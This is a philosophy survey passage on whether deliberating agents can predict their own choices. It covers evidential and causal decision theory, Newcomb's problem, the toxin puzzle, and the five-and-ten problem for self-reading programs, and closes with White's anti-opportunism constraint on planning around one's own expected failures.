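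Marušić and Schwenkler, in *Agency and Evidence*, go further and deny that the runner should base a forecast on such evidence. In their version, she has an 80 percent chance of following through. They think she should use this figure to judge how difficult the project is and whether to join a training group. If she also treats it as a forecast, she must conclude both that she will run and that there is a 20 percent chance she won't. That sounds odd, but she could naturally say that she intends to run and will probably manage it. They also concede that the 20 percent risk can prevent her from *knowing* that she will run, which suggests that it still affects what she should expect.

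Vavova's thesis allows credences about one's own acts, so it is compatible with most of what Hájek says. It also concerns a different kind of case from the strong thesis, which is about the choice an agent faces now. The marathon is difficult because of choices the woman will face over many months. Vavova considers easy choices, such as which wine to order, untroubling.

### Joyce and self-fulfilling beliefs

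In *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, Joyce (2007) accepts that people can have credences about their present options but thinks these credences are unusual. He holds that people who are deliberating are free to believe what they want about their own acts. If Anna is sure that her decision will control how she travels, becoming confident that she has decided to take the bus helps make that belief true. Her confidence is therefore evidence that the belief is true, and earlier evidence about her habits need not limit how confident she is. As she comes to see the bus as the better option, her credence that she will take it rises until she is certain and has made her decision.

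Liu and Price object that a self-fulfilling belief can still be subject to earlier evidence. If a coin has "The result is heads" written on its heads side and "The result is tails" on its tails side, whichever sentence lands face up is true, but people can still have evidence beforehand about how the coin will land.

Liu and Price think that what the philosopher Richard Moran calls "transparency" provides a better explanation. If someone asks Anna whether she believes it is raining, she looks out of the window instead of examining her mind. Similarly, if she is still deciding how to travel and someone asks what she is going to do, she considers the merits of the bus and the bicycle. Joyce says that she *may* ignore the evidence about her habits, but on Liu and Price's view she stops using it altogether when she deliberates.

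Liu and Price conclude that Joyce accepts the thesis he claims to reject. They take Levi's denial that people can predict their present choices to mean that people can't have beliefs about those choices based on ordinary evidence. Joyce says that people must predict their present choices, but on this reading he is counting partly formed intentions as beliefs, so he and Levi disagree only about words.

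Calling an agent's credence about his own choice an "intention" does not seem to remove the disagreement, because Joyce needs a number that can be combined with other probabilities. In Death in Damascus, for example, the man's credence of 0.7 that he will go to Damascus gives him a credence of 0.66 that Death is there. On the strong thesis, there is no number that can be used this way.

The example also casts doubt on another of Joyce's claims. According to Liu and Price, he thinks it is always fallacious to conclude that one should do something because one is likely, or unlikely, to do it. But the man who thinks "I am unlikely to go to Aleppo, so I should go to Aleppo" seems to be reasoning well. Joyce could answer that the man's real reason for going is that Death is probably not there, and that his own likely choice is only evidence of this. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019)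 also denies that it is fallacious for people to use their expectations about their own acts when they decide how to act.

### What the disagreement is about

Hieronymi gives a more ordinary example of a useful forecast. A player who expects to lose a match may decide to lose it on purpose to save her strength. Whether she will lose is still a separate question from whether to lose, but her expectation that she will lose is one of her reasons for deciding to do so.

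On this view, a forecast of one's own choice harms deliberation only when the evidence suggests that the agent will do something other than what her reasons support. For example, Anna might think she should cycle but have strong evidence that she will take the bus.

The wider dispute is partly about what counts as a prediction. Hájek notes that people can give each of a million lottery tickets the same tiny chance of winning without predicting which will win. Similarly, Anna can have a credence of 0.5 in taking the bus without predicting that she will take it. Liu and Price also allow that she might keep a record of last night's credence while she deliberates. They deny only that this forecast has its usual authority for her, and whether to call it a credence is mostly a matter of wording.

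Whether forecasts keep that authority during deliberation is a substantive question. In Hieronymi's adoption case, a woman who has not yet decided whether to adopt a child trusts her friend's prediction that she will. Suppose she starts to clear a room because she expects the child to live there. If Liu and Price are right, she cannot base her plans on that expectation while deliberating about the adoption. Hieronymi thinks she can, and nothing in the example suggests that clearing the room would force her to stop deliberating.

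## What follows for evidential decision theory and for predicting one's own future choices?

Evidential decision theory tells people to choose the act that would be the best news. To evaluate an act, an agent multiplies the value of each possible result by the probability of that result *given* the act, and then adds up the products. The usual definition of such a conditional probability is

P(result given act) = P(result and act) / P(act).

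The theory therefore seems to need the credences that the strong thesis forbids. Suppose Anna's credence that she will take the bus is 0.8, and her credence that she will take it and be late is 0.2. Then her credence that she will be late given that she takes the bus is 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. If she has no credence for taking the bus, she has nothing to divide by. The calculation also fails if she is sure that she will cycle, because it becomes 0/0, which is undefined, so she cannot evaluate taking the bus.

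### Conditional probabilities without act probabilities

Spohn suggested in 1978 that we drop the ratio definition of conditional credence and let Anna have the conditional credence directly, and Rabinowicz defends this proposal. Anna can know that one bus in four runs late without having any opinion about whether she will take the bus. Her credences then have gaps, which is acceptable as long as there is some consistent way to fill them. Rabinowicz would also apply the ratio rule only to acts with a probability above 0, so that she can keep a conditional credence for an act whose probability is 0.

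This changes the theory Richard Jeffrey first presented in 1965. Jeffrey worked out people's probabilities from their preferences among propositions, and he made no exception for propositions about their own acts. A version with gaps in these probabilities has to start from a less complete set of preferences. Jeffrey had accepted such gaps by 1996.

The gaps have to extend beyond the acts, however. For any event E that is more or less likely depending on act A,

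P(A) = [P(E) − P(E given not-A)] / [P(E given A) − P(E given not-A)].

Anna's credence that she would take a bet on cycling next month followed from the same formula. In this morning's choice, if she thinks she is more likely to be late by bus than by bicycle, she must give up her overall credence that she will be late. Evidential decision theory doesn't need that credence, because it uses only her chances of being late given each act, so the repair works for this choice.

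### Newcomb's problem

Levi thinks the repair fails in Newcomb's problem, the best-known case in which evidential and causal decision theory disagree. An agent may take only an opaque box, or take both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if she predicted that he would take both. Evidential theory usually favors taking only the opaque box, since doing so is good evidence that the million is there. Causal theory favors taking both, because the choice cannot change what is in the opaque box and the transparent box adds $1,000 either way.

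Suppose the agent's choice matches the prediction with probability 0.9, whichever prediction the predictor made. This is the probability of a choice given a prediction, but evidential theory needs the probability of a prediction given a choice. To get from one to the other, the agent needs a credence q that the predictor expected him to take one box. But q also fixes his credence about his own choice:

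P(one box) = 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.1 + 0.8q.

The probability that the million is there, given that he takes one box, is then 0.9q/(0.1 + 0.8q).

| q | Credence in taking one box | Chance of the million given one box | Chance of the million given both boxes | Expected dollars from one box | Expected dollars from both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 900,000 | 101,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.5 | 0.012 | 500,000 | about 13,200 |
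| 0.0001 | 0.10 | 0.0009 | 0.00001 | about 900 | about 1,010 |

The agent cannot ignore q, because evidential theory recommends taking both boxes when q is extremely close to 0 or 1. Levi concludes that if an agent cannot assign credences to its options while deliberating, Newcomb's problem is not a proper decision problem, and so the two theories do not conflict in it.

This conclusion depends on what the agent knows about the predictor. Suppose he learns instead that 90 percent of the people who took one box found the million, while only 10 percent of those who took both did. If he applies these figures to himself, he has the conditional credences that evidential theory needs and can use them without q, so Levi's argument doesn't rule out this version of the problem. But he can't also hold that his choice will match the prediction with probability 0.9 whichever prediction was made, because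 the two sets of figures together would force both q and his credence in taking one box to be 0.5.

Jeffrey also came to doubt that Newcomb's problem involves a real decision, because people who know of such strong correlations cannot see themselves as choosing freely. Joyce still regards the problem as a counterexample to evidential decision theory, because he thinks such correlations need not limit what deliberating agents believe about their own acts.

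Levi thinks the thesis also rules out causal decision theory wherever that theory conflicts with its rivals. Joyce answers in *Levi on causal decision theory* that the causal theory does not require agents to predict their own acts. That is true of Newcomb's problem, where taking both boxes brings $1,000 more whatever q is, but not of Death in Damascus, where the better choice depends on the man's credence about where he will go.

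In *Decision and Foreknowledge*, Gallow describes a case in which an agent's credence about his own choice affects what he should expect but not what he should do. A perfectly accurate predictor has put $100 in each of two boxes if she expected the agent to take the left one, and $10 in each if she expected him to take the right one. If his credence that he will take the left box is p, the causal value of either box is 100p + 10(1 − p). As p rises, he becomes more confident that each box contains $100, but the boxes remain equally good choices. On evidential decision theory, the left box is worth $100 and the right box $10. Gallow thinks that anyone who prefers the left box for this reason confuses control over their evidence with control over the money.

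### Eells and Spohn on the number of boxes

Ellery Eells defended evidential theory by arguing that it too recommends taking both boxes. Neither the choice nor the prediction causes the other, so a common cause must explain why they match. Eells assumed that this cause affects the choice only through the agent's beliefs and desires. An agent who knows his own beliefs and desires therefore learns nothing more about the prediction from his act, so taking both boxes has the best news value because it adds $1,000.

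In a later version, which Rabinowicz describes, this happens gradually. Taking one box looks like good news at first, so the agent's credence that he will do it rises. As he tracks his leanings, the act gives him less and less evidence about the prediction, until its news value equals its causal value. This defense relies on credences about one's present options, so a supporter of the strong thesis cannot use it. It also requires the agent to know his own mind very well but not perfectly. If he knew exactly what he wanted and was certain to act rationally, he could work out his choice, and the other act would have probability 0.

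Spohn had recommended taking both boxes since 1976, but he changed his mind in *Reversing 30 Years of Discussion*, where he argues that even causal theorists should take one. His argument separates the decision from the act that carries it out. If the agent decided early enough, his decision could have caused both the act and the prediction. Deciding to take one box would then cause the million to be put in the box, with no influence on the past.

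Spohn supports this with Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist offers someone $10,000 for intending, by midnight, to drink a toxin at noon the next day that causes a few hours of sickness. A brain scanner checks for the intention, and anyone who has it gets the money whether or not they later drink. By noon there is no reason to drink, so it is hard to see how anyone could form the intention. Spohn answers that someone who has really decided also refuses to reconsider, so this person decides before midnight, wins the money and drinks the toxin.

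The argument is more convincing for the toxin puzzle, where the scientist asks for an early decision, than for Newcomb's problem, where people usually hear of the boxes only after the predictor has filled them. Spohn suggests that a rational person may have been committed to taking one box all along and discovers this by deliberating, though he admits that this may be the weak part of his account. If he is right, the person in front of the boxes is going over a decision already made. But someone who had no such commitment when the predictor made her prediction still gains $1,000 by taking both boxes.

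Spohn has also softened the strong thesis. He now allows agents to have credences about their present acts, because they know what they have decided, but he denies that these credences help determine which act is best.

### Programs that can prove what they will do

The problem of dividing by zero also arises in research on artificial agents. A program that can read its own code might prove in advance what it will do. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, illustrate the danger with the "five-and-ten problem". A program can take $5 or $10 and is designed to get as much money as possible. It searches for proofs about what each choice would yield. If it finds a proof that taking the $5 yields more, it does so, and otherwise it takes the $10.

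This program takes the $5 if it searches for long enough, even though it seems bound to take the $10. Let S be the sentence "If the program takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0."

1. Suppose S has a proof. The program eventually finds the proof and takes the $5.
2. S is then true. Its first half is correct, and its second half begins with a false condition, since the program does not take the $10. In standard logic, an if-then sentence with a false condition counts as true.
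3. The program can follow this reasoning, so it can prove that *if* S has a proof, S is true.
4. According to Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, anything that can prove this about a sentence can also prove the sentence itself.
5. So the program proves S and takes the $5.

More thinking does not correct the mistake, because the program's choice makes the misleading sentence true.

A little uncertainty isn't enough to prevent such mistakes. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a robot that almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. The probability of disaster given that the robot goes right is well defined, but it reflects the damage rather than the path. The same worry applies to the repair of evidential theory, because an agent can have a conditional probability for every act and those probabilities can still be wrong.

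Vladimir Nesov and Vladimir Slepnev proposed a rule called "playing chicken with the universe", which appears in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*. Under this rule, if a program proves that it will not take an action, it takes that action immediately. Taking the action would make the proof's conclusion false, so a program whose methods prove only truths will never find such a proof.

Demski and Garrabrant suggest a looser version, in which an agent that is too sure of its action takes a different one. The agent therefore tries each action now and then and can learn from the results. But an unexpected act may have different results from a habitual one. For example, a security guard who steals once, unpredictably, may get away with it, but an employer who can recognize a habitual thief will not hire one.

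The rule about proofs resembles Levi's version of the weak thesis, on which every option must be consistent with what the agent fully believes. But Levi states a condition for an act to be an option, while the programmers add a safeguard to a particular design. The safeguard doesn't forbid a credence of 0.99, and the program's code still determines what it does.

The safeguard is also incomplete. *two issues with playing chicken with the universe* describes an agent that always pictures a number just before choosing it. Someone with scans of its brain might prove that it will picture 5 without first proving that it will choose 5. If it chose 10, it would also have to picture 10, which contradicts the fact that it pictures only one number. Anything follows from a contradiction, so one can again prove that choosing 10 would yield nothing.

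People rarely have this difficulty. Someone who is sure they will take the $10 can still see that taking the $5 would leave them worse off, even if they think they would have to be blind to do it. This suggests that certainty about one's choice harms only agents that judge the alternatives in the wrong way.

### Predicting an agent who hears the prediction

Amanda Askell argues in *Does deliberation limit prediction?* that there are limits on predicting free agents even with full information about them. In her example, a machine predicts people's acts with 99 percent accuracy as long as they don't see its predictions. When Bob, a rebel, sees the probability the machine gives to an act, he refuses to do the act if the probability is at least 50 percent and does it otherwise.

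Bob can produce this result by following a completely fixed rule rather than acting at random. Three assumptions cannot all hold: that the machine always predicts correctly, that Bob always defies the prediction he sees, and that someone shows it to him. Askell's claim is weaker than Levi's because it allows many accurate self-predictions, but it also covers other people's predictions. Bob can still be predictable in general under this claim, because a second machine whose predictions were kept secret from him could predict what he would do after seeing the first machine's prediction.

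Bob could also predict his own act and then do the opposite. Askell thinks the conflict is easier to escape in this case. Perhaps Bob cannot help forming an accurate prediction between settling on an act and doing it, in which case he can never defy his final prediction.

### Forecasting later choices

Levi thinks people can predict their later choices just as they predict other people's. Frederic Schick disagrees, and extends the weak thesis to choices people expect to face later. Schick regards next month's act as already an option, since someone can agonize today over what to do next month.

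Rabinowicz uses a game to show what planners would lose if they could not predict their own later choices. Xavier moves first. If he stops the game, he and Yvonne get 9 each. If he goes on, Yvonne can stop, which leaves both with nothing, or pass the choice back to him. He can then stop, which also leaves both with nothing, or go on, which gives them 10 each.

Going on at every turn is best for both players. But Xavier should give up a safe 9 only if he expects to go on at his last turn and expects Yvonne to count on that. If r is his credence that he will go on at the end, and s is his credence that Yvonne will pass the choice back, going on now is worth 10rs. This is more than 9 only when rs is above 0.9, so even if he is sure that Yvonne will pass the choice back, he must be more than 90 percent confident that he will go on at the end.

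Rabinowicz aims this example at Schick, but it is a bigger problem for anyone who extends the *strong* thesis to later choices. Schick forbids only certainty, so Xavier could be 95 percent confident in himself and go on. Under the extended strong thesis, he would have no value for r and could not compare the risky move with the safe one. Levi can allow him a value for r because r is a credence about a later choice *given* his present one.

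Levi also concludes that choosing one move at a time differs from choosing a complete plan at the start, though game theorists often treat the two as equivalent. In his view, Xavier can predict his last move if he has to wait to choose it, but not if he could settle it now, because it would then be one of his present options.

Sometimes an agent cannot separate the present choice from a later one. In the problem of the absent-minded driver, which Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein introduced, a driver needs to take the second exit from a highway, but he can't tell the exits apart or remember whether he has already passed one. Suppose the second exit is worth 4 to him, the first 0, and driving past both 1. If he is at the first exit, driving on is worth 4(1 − p) + p, or 4 − 3p, where p is the probability that he will also drive past the next one, so he needs to predict what he will do there.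 But he knows that he will have the same information at the next exit and reason in the same way, so in predicting that choice he also predicts his present one. Rabinowicz counts this as a possible difficulty for the strong thesis. Levi's distinction between present and later choices does not help, because the driver does not know which choice he is making.

### Planning around one's own failures

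Even if people can predict their later choices, they might misuse the predictions as excuses. White, in *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, asks when expecting to behave badly can justify a different plan. A man would like to call his mother on Mother's Day, but he knows their calls usually end with him saying something cruel. An email would be colder than a kind call but better than a cruel one, so White thinks the man may reasonably send one.

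Pierre has promised to keep a friend's embarrassing secret. He expects to reveal it sooner or later, so he decides to tell it now, when it will get a laugh. White thinks this is wrong, even though Pierre's reasoning seems to have the same form.

Expected value alone may not distinguish the cases. Suppose a kind call is worth 10, an email 4 and a cruel call −10, and the man has a 60 percent chance of being cruel if he calls. Calling is worth −2, so he should send the email. Now suppose keeping the secret forever is worth 10, telling it later 0, and telling it now 1 because of the laugh. If Pierre has only a 5 percent chance of keeping it forever, trying to keep it is worth 0.5, so he should tell it now.

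White's solution restricts the reasons that can count in favor of the second-best plan. A reason cannot count if it also favors that plan over the *ideal* course of action but is outweighed in that comparison. The wish to spare the mother's feelings is also a reason to make a kind call, so it can justify the email. The laugh is a reason to betray the friend, but loyalty outweighs it, so it cannot count. Without the laugh, telling the secret now is worth 0, and trying to keep it is better. White calls this an "anti-opportunism constraint" because it stops people from profiting from their own expected failings.

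The constraint does not require Pierre to ignore his weakness. If he expects that he would otherwise reveal the secret later, when it would harm his friend much more, he may reveal it now to limit the damage. The constraint is harder to accept when the benefit goes to someone else. White says Pierre may not betray his friend even to cheer up a person who needs it. But if Pierre is certain to tell the secret tomorrow, waiting may help nobody. White replies that by telling it now Pierre would be treating his disloyalty as a convenience, but this seems less important when the other person's need is serious.

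In another case, Patty is trying to quit smoking but keeps a nearly full pack of cigarettes to save $10 if she relapses. The constraint allows this because saving money does not conflict with quitting for good, but keeping the pack makes a relapse more likely. White considers adding a rule that gives less weight to the cost of failure when an act, such as throwing the pack away, helps a person succeed. He is unsure whether the rule is necessary, because even a small increase in Patty's chance of quitting may be worth more than $10.
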